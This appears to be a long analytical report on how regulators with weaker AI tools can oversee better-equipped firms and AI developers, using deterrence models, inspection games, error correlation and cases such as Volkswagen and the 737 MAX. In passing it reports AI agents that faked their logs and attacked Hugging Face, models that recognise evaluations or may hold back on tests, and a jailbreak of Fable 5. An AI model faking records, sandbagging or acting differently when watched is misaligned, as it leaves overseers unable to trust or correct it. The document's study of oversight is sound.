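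| Tracing a trade | Match the records of the buyer, the seller and the exchange | Usually | Whether the parties falsified their records together |
| Finding what a report omits | Compare it with an independent list, or search for gaps | Only if there is a list | Omissions that nobody thought to look for |
| Judging whether a risk argument is sound | Weigh the assumptions and look for missing dangers | Rarely, and a strong tool may fail too | Whether the conclusion is true |

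A supervisor can reproduce an output without understanding the model, but needs access to it. A bank that rents a closed model can't hand over the weights, so its supervisor would have to rent the same version, which the supplier may have changed or withdrawn. Even the same version can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, and many models generate text partly at random. The bank would have to record the model's settings, and the supervisor might have to accept a close match instead of an exact one.

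Tracing a trade depends more on legal powers than on AI. The supervisor needs records from companies other than the bank, and a modest model can help match names and dates in different formats. If the bank has left a trade out of its books, the supervisor may find it in the other party's records.

Without such records, omissions are much harder to find. A tool can test a wrong number because it is on the page, but to find an omission, the overseer first has to think of what should have been there. Checking every sentence doesn't help, because they may all be true.

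With an independent list of what should be included, a tool can look for omissions by matching items against the list. Perez-Cruz and colleagues used the capital rules as their list when they looked for gaps in bank bond prospectuses. METR used a random sample of messages in the same way to estimate how much its transcripts were missing. Without a list, a frontier model may well find omissions that a weaker one would miss. But once it has identified an omission, a person or a cheaper tool can often confirm it.

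Risk arguments are even harder to check. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous abilities. An overseer can confirm that the tests took place and that the scores are correct, but will have much more trouble judging whether better tests would have found dangerous abilities, whether the model held back, or whether it could cause harm in some way that nobody tested.

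Breaking the argument into steps helps only up to a point. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. There is also no answer key for training or testing a tool. Even the experienced researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed at first, so an overseer would struggle to show that any model was good at this kind of judgement.

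### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

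British officials had thus confirmed the developers' discovery. That fits the idea that checking is easier than finding, but it doesn't show that a weak tool would have been enough to check it. Whitehouse did not explain how anyone had checked the discovery. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, so it may have relied on the work of the NSA, which is not a weak checker. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities, and the agency had been using Mythos since April.

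A separate set of findings is better evidence because the checkers explained what they did. On 16 November, Anthropic shared results on lattices, the mathematics behind several new encryption standards, with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group lists 21 academic and industry cryptographers and doesn't say whether it has any formal authority, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026).

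Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's new attack was important in theory but no practical threat to the standards. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 (a 302-digit number) steps on a quantum computer. The cryptographers used AI models to help with this estimate but did not name them, so it isn't clear whether weaker models would have been enough.

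Anthropic had also told CIRG that it had found no better way to attack these systems with ordinary computers. CIRG had to take Anthropic's word for that, because an unsuccessful search produces no attack to check. CIRG urged AI developers to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Outsiders could use such a record to judge how thorough the search had been, though it would not prove that no attack exists.

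The companies withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders had no way to check the discoveries that worried the US government. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts trying to work out the missing details from hints. One of them, Filippo Valsorda, drew an inference from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out.

If the companies had a working attack, they could prove it without revealing their method. An outsider would create a new pair of keys, publish the public key and ask the companies for the private one. Anyone could quickly check the answer. But VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption and only believed they could with enough computing power. They would probably have failed this test with full-strength keys, even though their discovery was real.

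The officials also confirmed only what the companies had disclosed. If a developer had kept another discovery to itself, the NSA would have needed access to the developer's records or a model strong enough to make the same discovery.

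## How much must an overseer be able to detect?

An overseer can deter a firm from breaking the rules while missing most violations, as long as the penalty is large enough. If a violation would earn the firm 10 million and the penalty is 100 million, a detection rate just above 10% makes the violation unprofitable on average. The overseer needs a much higher rate if the firm can't be made to pay, if the harm is irreversible or if nobody meant to break the rule. A firm that knows which tool the overseer uses may be able to evade it almost every time.

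### When a violation stops paying

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In Becker's model, the value that an offender expects from an offence is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain, f is the penalty, p is the chance of conviction and U is the value the offender puts on an amount of money. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to Y − pf. A violation therefore doesn't pay when

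p × f > Y

With a gain of 10 million and a penalty of 100 million, p must be above 10%. If the overseer also takes back the 10 million, the threshold falls to about 9%.

The chance of conviction, p, is lower than the tool's detection rate, because the overseer also has to look at the right records and prove its case. If a supervisor examines a quarter of a bank's trades, its tool catches 60% of the violations among them, and 80% of those cases end in a penalty, then p is 12%. A tool that caught 80% would raise p to 16%, but the supervisor could also reach 16% by keeping the original tool and examining a third of the trades.

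Raising the penalty works as well in theory as raising the chance of conviction and costs the overseer much less, but courts may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is very severe. Becker also cites two studies of serious crimes in US states, which usually found that the chance of conviction had a stronger effect than the punishment. The studies covered crimes such as robbery and car theft in the 1960s or earlier, and a large company may behave differently.

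### When deterrence is not enough

If the law caps the penalty at 20 million, the overseer has to catch more than half of violations that earn 10 million to deter them. If the cap is below 10 million and the firm keeps its gain, even certain detection won't deter it. Bankruptcy has the same effect as a cap. A firm with only 30 million in assets can't pay a penalty of 100 million, so the overseer has to catch more than a third. The manager who chose to break the rule may also have collected a bonus and left by the time the firm pays.

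The condition compares the penalty with the firm's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. An AI developer might save 10 million by neglecting security and so lose control of a dangerous model. A 10% chance of a large fine may deter most developers, but if one misjudges the odds, the fine can't undo the damage. In cases like this, the overseer needs a high chance of detecting the violation before the harm occurs.

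*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analysed a similar problem at nuclear and chemical plants. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, but by then it may be too late, so inspectors make less intensive visits in between. A cheap AI tool that runs every week could serve the same purpose in supervision, even if it misses a lot each time.

The threat of a penalty can't deter unintended violations that a firm doesn't know about. For example, a bank's AI model may understate the risk of thousands of loans without anyone intending it. The threat gives the bank a reason to look for such errors, but if the overseer finds 10% of the ones the bank misses, the other 90% stay in the accounts. A stronger tool has the clearest advantage in finding these errors, which may become more common as firms hand more work to AI.

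### Does checking again help?

If each check has a 10% chance of finding a violation and the checks are independent, the chance that 22 checks all miss it is 0.9^22, or about 10%. So an overseer with a very poor tool could find about 90% of violations by using it 22 times.

Repeated runs of one model are far from independent. A detection rate of 10% could mean that the model has a 10% chance of noticing any given violation on each run, so more runs would find more violations. It could also mean that the model always recognises one kind of violation, which makes up 10% of the total, and never recognises the rest, so 22 runs would find only what the first run found. Real models fall somewhere in between, and the evidence suggests they are close to the second case.

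In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) repeatedly asked 15 open-weight models for rough numerical estimates. When the same model answered the same question twice, the correlation between its errors was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the errors always moved together. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the errors had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%. When copies of a model debated their answers, they agreed much more afterward but were hardly more accurate.

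A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent checks:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of checks and r is the average correlation between their errors. Thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers. Using different models helps, but their errors are still correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise that above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

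These numbers measure the benefit of pooling votes or estimates, so they don't convert directly into the chance that at least one check finds a violation. Another of Kohli's results comes closer to measuring that chance. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, so an overseer that ran all nine would have had no correct answer to those 51. If the models' errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected.

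A second check adds the most when it uses different evidence, such as the other party's records or an interview with the trader, and the least when it uses a model the firm has already run on its own report.

### What false alarms cost

A tool that flags too many honest firms uses up reviewers' time. In this invented example, an agency receives 10,000 filings, 100 of them bad. The weaker tool finds 60% of the bad filings and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The stronger tool finds 80% and wrongly flags 2%. A reviewer needs four hours to check each flagged filing and always reaches the right answer.

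| | Weaker tool | Stronger tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bad filings flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Honest filings flagged | 495 | 198 |
| Total flagged | 555 | 278 |
| Share of flags that are real | 11% | 29% |
| Hours to review every flag | 2,220 | 1,112 |
| Hours per bad filing found | 37 | 14 |

If staff time is short, the stronger tool's advantage is larger than the difference between its 80% detection rate and the weaker tool's 60%. An agency with 1,112 hours could review every flag from the stronger tool and find 80 bad filings. With the weaker tool, it could review only half of the flags and would find about 30 bad filings.

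But if the penalty is ten times the gain, the agency needs to catch only slightly more than 10 of the 100 to make violations unprofitable. Catching 10 takes about 370 hours with the weaker tool and 139 with the stronger one. With no tool, staff would have to pick filings at random, which would take about 4,000 hours. So the weaker tool provides most of the saving. An agency that can spare 370 hours doesn't need the stronger tool for deterrence, though it might still want it for finding honest mistakes.

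The share of flags that are real falls as violations become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 filings were bad, about 1% of the weaker tool's flags and about 4% of the stronger tool's would be real. For very rare violations, an overseer may benefit more from a lower false-alarm rate than from a higher detection rate.

### How firms and inspectors respond to each other

The calculations so far treat the detection rate as fixed, but firms and inspectors adapt to each other. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes a branch of game theory about such contests, in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who may manipulate the data to hide a violation.

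Avenhaus models ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, inspections would be a waste of money, but if inspections stopped, passengers would stop paying. In equilibrium, inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, so that dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of one check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.20 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 2% would dodge the fare. A method that halved the cost of a check would also halve the share of fare dodgers, even if it was no better at catching them.

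Munich's actual figures roughly matched the recommended rate of checks, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

Avenhaus also adds false alarms to a model of arms-control inspections, which weaken deterrence a little because an honest party may be accused anyway. The firm that would gain 10 million from a violation, but lose the gain and pay 100 million if caught, is deterred by a detection rate of about 9%. If an honest firm has a 5% chance of a false accusation that costs it 20 million, the required rate rises to 10%.

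False alarms also harm the inspector, so an inspector who expects everyone to comply is tempted not to inspect, and the other side is then tempted to cheat. The inspector can prevent this by committing in advance to inspect every time and announcing a level of strictness at which the other side does best to comply. An overseer can therefore benefit from publishing how often and how strictly it checks, provided that firms believe it. This argument does not extend to publishing what its checks tend to miss.

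### A firm can test the tool first

If an overseer uses an openly available model, a firm can secretly run its drafts through its own copy as often as it likes and learn what the model misses. A rented closed model offers only limited protection, since the firm may be able to rent the same one, although the supplier might notice the tests. The firm can't copy the overseer's questions, its choice of cases or the records it gets from others.

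Companies do adapt to published tools. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, by Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes how companies responded to a list of negative financial words that two researchers published in 2011. Investors' software came to rely on the list to judge the tone of company reports. After 2011, companies that expected many automated downloads of their reports began to avoid the listed words, but they made no such change for words on an older, general-purpose list. These companies were trying to appeal to investors, and choosing gentler words is legal and easy. It is much harder to hide a loss from a supervisor who also has the other party's records.

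The Federal Reserve has had a similar argument about its stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and help to set how much capital they must hold. In October 2025 its board proposed to publish the models and scenarios for comment. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025), a member of the board, objected that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and make their balance sheets look safer at the time of the test. He noted that the proposal included a prediction of more gaming but no attempt to measure its effect on capital. He also warned that the Fed could not take the details back after publishing them.

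The Federal Reserve's board adopted the stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The case for openness is serious. Banks had sued for more say in the tests, which determine their capital, and their trade associations argued that openness makes the tests more accurate and helps banks to plan, according to the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍). The Fed expects no material change in overall capital requirements. An overseer that penalises firms on the basis of an AI tool's findings may well face the same demand for openness about how the tool works.

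Adaptation makes a tool's average detection rate misleading. If half of all violators revise their filings until the tool flags nothing, a tool that used to catch 60% of violators still catches 30%, well above the 10% needed. But the violators who adapted face almost no risk and still profit from the violation. To deter them too, the agency in the earlier example would have to review one filing in ten at random, which takes 4,000 hours. A stronger tool wouldn't reduce those hours if firms could test their filings on it too.

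### When the firm produces more than the overseer can read

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much is achieved. The paper is about AI companies that use AI to do their research, but the definition suits other firms too. Automation can widen the gap because AI agents work faster than people and produce more decisions to review. It can also narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs and an overseer can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees. The paper also distinguishes the ability to oversee from the oversight that takes place, so an agency that buys a frontier model but doesn't read what it flags has increased only its ability to oversee.

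How much an overseer can read depends on its budget. Suppose a bank's 10,000 agents produce 10 billion tokens of records a day, and its supervisor can spend $10,000 a day reading them. The weaker model costs $1 per million tokens and the stronger one $2.50, about the price ratio AISI found between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. As before, the weaker model catches 60% of the violations in the records it reads, and the stronger one catches 80%.

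| | Share read by weaker model | Violations caught | Share read by stronger model | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents | 100% | 60% | 40% | 32% |
| 100,000 agents | 10% | 6% | 4% | 3.2% |

The weaker model catches more because it can read more. At these detection rates, the stronger model is worth paying for only if it costs less than a third more per token. This comparison leaves out false alarms, and counting them would favour the stronger model. An overseer short of money for computing should lean towards the weaker model, and one short of staff towards the stronger.

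With 100,000 agents, both models fall below the 10% detection rate that deterrence requires when the penalty is ten times the gain. The oversight gap is 4 percentage points with the weaker model and almost 7 with the stronger one. The supervisor could close the gap by using the weaker model to read one record in six, for about $16,700 a day. It could also keep its budget and either seek a larger penalty or concentrate on the business lines where a violation would be most profitable.

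An overseer doesn't always have to read more when a firm's AI system makes more decisions. If 1% of the decisions break a rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation, whether the system made 100,000 decisions or 100 million. A tool that catches 60% of such violations needs a sample of about 500 for the same chance of catching one, provided it has no blind spot for that kind of violation. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a recurring fault, and a weak tool may be enough. But if the danger lies in a single decision among 100 million, a sample of this size will almost certainly miss it, so the overseer has to read nearly everything or know where to look.

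## How have regulators coped with better-equipped firms before?

Regulators were at a technical disadvantage long before firms had AI. They have done best when they could measure results themselves or get the right records, and worst when they relied on a firm's own account of its technology. Better tools sometimes helped, but regulators more often lacked data, tests that firms couldn't predict, or the will to act.

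### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and greatly reduced them in normal driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had good laboratories, but they used published driving cycles, so Volkswagen knew what its software had to recognise. The EPA also tested only a few dozen cars a year that were already in use. For more than five years, neither those tests nor the ones that carmakers had to run themselves revealed a problem.

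The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned the study that found Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions. It wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, and it expected the models sold in America to prove it. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University, which proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received about $69,387, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. Few American rental agencies stocked diesels, so the team moved the project to Los Angeles. There it found three cars, from two rental agencies and a private owner: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, according to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016).

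The team measured each car's exhaust with a portable instrument on board, on five routes covering motorways, city streets and hills. It also took the Volkswagens to CARB's laboratory, where it checked the instrument against CARB's equipment and ran the standard test. Both cars passed, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre against a limit of 0.044.

On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about 10 times the limit. The BMW's results made it harder to blame the other cars' high readings on the instrument or on diesel engines in general.

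These measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. The team finished testing in May 2013 and delivered its report a year later. In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall, which did little to reduce emissions. The company confessed in September 2015, 28 months after the tests. According to the EPA's notice of violation, it did so only when the agencies made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

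The agencies made their next discovery without outside help. CARB (2015) told Volkswagen in a November letter that it had added new screening tests to the standard cycles and tried them on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. On the same day, the EPA accused the company of cheating with its larger engines too. CARB already had the laboratory and the right to test the cars, but it had lacked a test that the software could not recognise.

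The case eventually covered about 590,000 cars. Volkswagen agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and a further $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The criminal penalty alone was about 40,000 times the university's award, though this leaves out what the agencies spent on their own investigations. Volkswagen had settled an earlier American case over defeat devices in 1974 for $120,000, which was hardly enough to deter a large carmaker.

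### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and then rebounded. More than 300 shares and funds lost over 60% of their value, and some shares that had just traded at $30 sold for a penny. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, could not explain what had happened. It took nearly five months to produce an accurate picture of the day's orders, according to the SEC's own *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012).

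The fastest trading firms followed every exchange in tiny fractions of a second, but the SEC had to combine separate records from exchanges and brokers. Its economists wanted to know whether buyers had disappeared before prices fell, so they needed the order books (the lists of offers to buy and sell) for thousands of stocks. At first they could not remove duplicate orders or put events in the right sequence. They eventually recovered about 90% of the day's activity, using more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges.

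The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had finished a second-by-second analysis of the main share-index future by early July. It had the contract's full order book from a single exchange. The SEC's task was also much larger, but the state of the records caused most of its delay.

Before they had an explanation, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a trial system that paused trading in a share whose price moved too sharply. Such a pause works whether or not anyone understands why the price moved.

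In July 2012 the SEC bought a better system from Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, paying $2.5 million for the first year, according to American Banker's *SEC to Monitor Stock Markets in Real Time*. Gregg Berman, an SEC official, said the agency had been "way behind even the most basic market participant" and would now match or surpass most of them. The system, MIDAS, went live in 2013 and collects about 1 billion records a day, according to the SEC's *MIDAS* (2024). In 2010, gathering and organising the data had occupied dozens of people at one time or another over many weeks. An SEC economist quoted in Flanagan's *SEC Has MIDAS Touch* (2014) said the same work could now take a few days or less.

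WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* pointed out that the SEC had chosen a supplier under its own jurisdiction. This made the purchase awkward in the same way as renting a frontier model from a developer. Tradeworx also hosted the system, so the SEC presumably had to trust the company not to look at the agency's searches. But the system ran on market data that anyone could buy, so the SEC could have checked suspicious results against another copy of the data.

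MIDAS could not show orders inside private trading venues, which then handled about a third of all trading. It also could not identify the customers behind orders. The SEC wrote in its 2012 rule that if a manipulator spread trades across several brokers, "no amount of technical sophistication and securities market insight" would reveal the scheme without a consistent customer identifier.

The rule therefore required the industry to build a common record of every order, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC had proposed it less than three weeks after the crash, at an estimated cost of $4 billion to build and $2 billion a year to run. The final version let firms report by the next morning instead of immediately. Even so, brokers did not start reporting until 2020.

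In 2016 the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was expected to cost at most $55 million a year to run. By 2025 the forecast had passed $248 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. The SEC then relaxed some requirements, and CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) came to $156.4 million, more than half of it for cloud hosting. That is over 60 times what the SEC paid for its first year of MIDAS. The two systems do different jobs, but the gap suggests that getting complete data can cost an overseer, or the firms that pay for it, far more than the tool that analyses the data.

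The audit trail's funding was also insecure. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported that a court invalidated its funding plan in July 2025. The 2026 budget assumed no fee income and showed the reserves running out by the end of September. In a letter that August, SEC chair Atkins told staff to draft a rule under which the SEC would take over the system (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). He did not expect the change to be complete until late 2027, more than 17 years after the crash.

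### Banks' models of their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. Riskier loans require more capital. In 2004 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models if their supervisors approved.

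Banks knew their borrowers better than any supervisor did and had more people to build models. A supervisor could inspect a model's mathematics and documentation but could not easily tell whether a predicted default rate of 1% should have been 2%, because most borrowers repay and those who default may do so years later. Banks also had a reason to choose the lower figure, because it reduced the capital they needed.

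Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that German banks did understate risk. The banks had moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, which allowed a comparison between loans under the old and new rules at the same bank. The banks' predicted default rates for loans under the new rules were too low, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points in an earlier version of the paper. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk. Banks also understated risk more where they had more to gain from it.

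Supervisors could find some of these problems without a better model, by comparing banks' risk estimates. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. The differences were large enough to move a bank's capital ratio from 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the estimates of American banks that had shared in the same large loans, and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Supervisors can use such differences to decide where to look, though the differences alone don't show which bank is right.

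In 2017 the Basel Committee added a floor for banks' risk-weighted assets (their assets adjusted for risk). A bank can't use a figure below 72.5% of the result of a standard calculation, even if its own models produce one. If the standard calculation gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion. The supervisor doesn't have to prove that the models are wrong.

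The floor limits the gain from understating risk, but a bank can still use its models to cut the standard figure by up to 27.5%. The floor can also raise the requirement for a bank whose loans really are safe. That bank may then prefer riskier loans, which earn more interest and may need little or no extra capital while the floor applies. The EU has also been slow to apply the rule. It introduced the floor in 2025 at 50% of the standard figure and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions lasting longer.

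### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, wrong readings from a single sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had approved the aircraft.

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its technical checks, because it lacks the staff and specialists to do them all. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's Inspector General. Such delegation is not always reckless, since American air travel became much safer over decades in which the FAA relied on it heavily.

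With MCAS, however, the FAA delegated so much that it could no longer judge the manufacturer's work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel with experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. In 2016 Boeing had changed MCAS so that each activation could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

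Boeing also withheld evidence. In its final report of September 2020, the House transportation committee described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the results "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

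After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. A more powerful tool might have helped the FAA understand MCAS earlier, but by December 2018 the agency had a sufficiently alarming estimate and chose not to ground the fleet.

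The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months after the second crash. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. By then Congress had passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over their employees who act on its behalf.

### When weaker overseers succeeded

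| Case | Could outsiders measure the outcome? | Did the overseer have the records it needed? | Was there a simple safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Yes, by driving the cars | Not the software's purpose, until Volkswagen confessed | A fixed emissions limit |
| 2010 crash | Yes, prices were public | Only after months of work | Trading pauses, added afterwards |
| Bank models | Only years later, as loans defaulted | Mostly | A capital floor, added afterwards |
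| 737 MAX | Not safely, once passengers were aboard | No, Boeing withheld some | None that prevented the crashes |

Independent measurement worked best when it was cheap, quick and hard for the firm to anticipate. The university team could measure Volkswagen's exhaust emissions without understanding the car's software. Bank supervisors could not rely on outcomes in the same way, because the outcome that would have exposed a bad model might be ten years away. For an aircraft, the outcome may be a crash, so a regulator has to test the system itself before anyone boards.

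Rights to data mattered most when the evidence was spread across many firms. In 2010 the SEC could ask any exchange for its records, but the exchanges' records were not compatible. The FAA could have demanded Boeing's simulator results for the 737 MAX, but only if it had known enough to ask for them. That case is a reason for caution in applying the aviation precedent that Wills cites, because a right to information is of little use if the regulator delegates deciding what matters.

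Simple floors and limits were useful when supervisors could not settle the technical question, but they also imposed burdens, some of which fell on honest firms. None of these measures would have worked without a regulator prepared to use its powers. The EPA and CARB got Volkswagen to confess by refusing to approve its new cars, while the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying despite its own estimate of the crash risk.

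These cases are famous because the problems came to light, so they can't show how often weaker overseers miss problems altogether. Volkswagen's cheating might have lasted much longer if the ICCT had not happened to want data on American diesels.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

AI changes faster than any of these technologies. When Volkswagen confessed, 28 months after the tests, its cars were still on the road with much the same software. In 28 months, at the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, the AI frontier would advance by about four times the average gap between the best open and closed models. The firm would probably replace its model several times during an investigation that long.

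American bank regulators have signalled that AI is advancing too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, according to Stanley (2026) in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. Limits on outcomes should last longer than rules about technology. For example, a limit on nitrogen oxides applies to any engine, and a limit on the share of misleading letters a bank sends could apply to any model that writes them.

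Regulators face a harder problem if nobody at the firm understands what its AI is doing. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the defeat device, and Boeing's knew about the simulator test, so regulators could in principle have learned the truth by asking the right person. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Regulators can make a company investigate by threatening to withhold approval, but the company can't give them an explanation it doesn't have.

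The 2010 crash is the closest of the four cases to this situation. No firm had planned it, and investigators worked out what happened from records of thousands of separate decisions. AI agents leave records too, but these may be less trustworthy. Several parties keep their own record of a share trade, but an agent's log may exist only on the developer's computers, and some of the OpenAI agents that METR investigated had faked their logs.

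An AI model might also behave differently in a test even if nobody designed it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models of early 2025 could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Volkswagen's software needed the same ability to cheat, although a model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it. The obvious remedy is again to measure behaviour in ordinary use. An overseer can do that fairly easily with a bank's customer-service model, by posing as a customer or sampling real conversations. But it can't rent a developer's unreleased model the way the university team rented its cars, so it would need the developer's permission or a legal right to examine how the company uses the model internally.

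Simple floors are also harder to apply to frontier AI. The Basel Committee could draw on long records of loan losses when it set its standard calculation. Nobody has a comparable record of serious accidents with frontier AI, so a regulator would have to set any numerical floor largely by judgement. That may be acceptable where a mistake only makes a product more expensive, but if the harm could be irreversible, a floor set too low might allow it.

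## How much independence does an overseer gain by running open weights?

An overseer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines gains almost complete confidentiality and access that nobody can cut off remotely. It gains much less independence of judgement, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. It also comes to depend on expensive hardware, on somebody's willingness to release the next model, and usually on a Chinese developer.

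### How customers lost Claude twice in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government sent the company an export-control order on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

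The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor because weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

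Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. An overseer that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again in July, because Opus 4.8 might now be answering some requests.

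The dispute with the Pentagon affected far more overseers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, but the designation mainly concerned defence work. Civilian agencies lost Claude because of a separate order from President Trump on 27 February. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, then removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule and its AI site, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*.

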